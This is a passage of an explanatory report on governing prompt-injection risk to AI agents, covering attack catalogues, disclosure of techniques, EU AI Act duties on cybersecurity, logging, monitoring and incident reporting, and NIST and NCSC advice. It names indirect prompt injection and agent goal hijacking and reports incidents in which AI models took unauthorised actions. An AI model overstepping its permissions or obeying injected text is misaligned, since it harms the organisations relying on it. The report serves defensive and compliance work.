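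Catalogues of attack techniques give people in different companies the same name for an attack. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, maintains ATLAS, which describes methods of attacking AI systems and includes indirect prompt injection as a distinct technique. OWASP has a separate top-ten list for agents, which ranks hijacking of an agent's goals first. But these catalogues are too general to train a detector on, and they don't show whether a technique still works on current models.

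A useful record of an attack technique would describe how it works and list each model it was tried on, the tools and defences in place, and the number of attempts and successes. Defenders could then see which of their agents to test first. Working examples would help them more but would also help attackers, so a sensible compromise is to publish the description and give the examples only to vetted defenders. Telling vendors before publishing is also harder when ten of them have the same problem, because the attack is more likely to leak when more people know about it before it is fixed.

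### Duties under EU law

The EU AI Act has the most detailed binding rules on these subjects, but most of them apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An assistant that summarises supplier emails probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if the personnel department used it to rank applicants.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Under the Act, a provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it.

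| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires for high-risk systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, cybersecurity | Providers | Resilience against outsiders who try to change how the system behaves | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26, use | Deployers | Monitoring, logs, and telling the provider and authorities about risks and incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 72, monitoring after sale | Providers | A plan for collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's life | Probably the same dates in practice |
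| 73, incident reports | Providers | Reports of serious incidents to the authorities | Probably the same dates in practice |

The duties in Articles 72 and 73 are probably postponed too. The postponement doesn't name the chapter that contains them, but it does cover the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and it is hard to see how a provider could owe a duty for a high-risk system before those rules apply. Systems already on the market by the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

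The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires AI systems to have consistent cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle" and, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A detector that worked well at launch but is never updated would be hard to reconcile with the lifecycle requirement. But the article sets no maximum attack success rate. It leaves measurement to future benchmarks, and a benchmark with fixed attacks would go out of date like any other fixed attack set. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte et al., also finds shortcomings in these provisions.

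Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data-protection law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. If a vendor hosts the assistant and keeps the logs, the deployer may have little to retain, which is another reason to secure access by contract. Employers must also inform affected workers before using a high-risk system at work.

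Monitoring under Article 72 depends on data from other parties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* says that deployers *may* provide the information the provider analyses. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, Article 73 gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, reports generally go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities.

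The same article could delay a fix. A provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The wording doesn't clearly cover emergency repairs. The safest course is to save a copy of the system and its logs, impose the temporary block, and notify the authorities before retraining.

Stolen contracts may not count as a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Other laws may apply sooner. Since 2018 the EU's data-protection law has required companies to report most personal data breaches, generally within 72 hours, whether or not an AI system was involved. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance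 for serious AI incidents* notes that financial companies must report major computer incidents under a separate law, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report under Article 55 of the AI Act.

### Official advice

Guidance from NIST and the NCSC is voluntary for most private companies. NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies already use, to generative models, predictive systems and agents (Waters, 2025, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*). A company that already follows the catalogue could then add controls for its agents without starting a separate programme.

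The NCSC published advice on agents in May 2026, then further advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. It calls the August advice interim and is preparing formal guidance to replace it. It recommends not relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. In the May advice, the NCSC asked organisations to start small and to have a response plan that covers misuse and loss of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

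A customer can make such advice binding by contract. A company that buys the email assistant could require its vendor to follow the NCSC's advice, report injections within a set number of days and hand over the logs, years before the AI Act would require anything similar.
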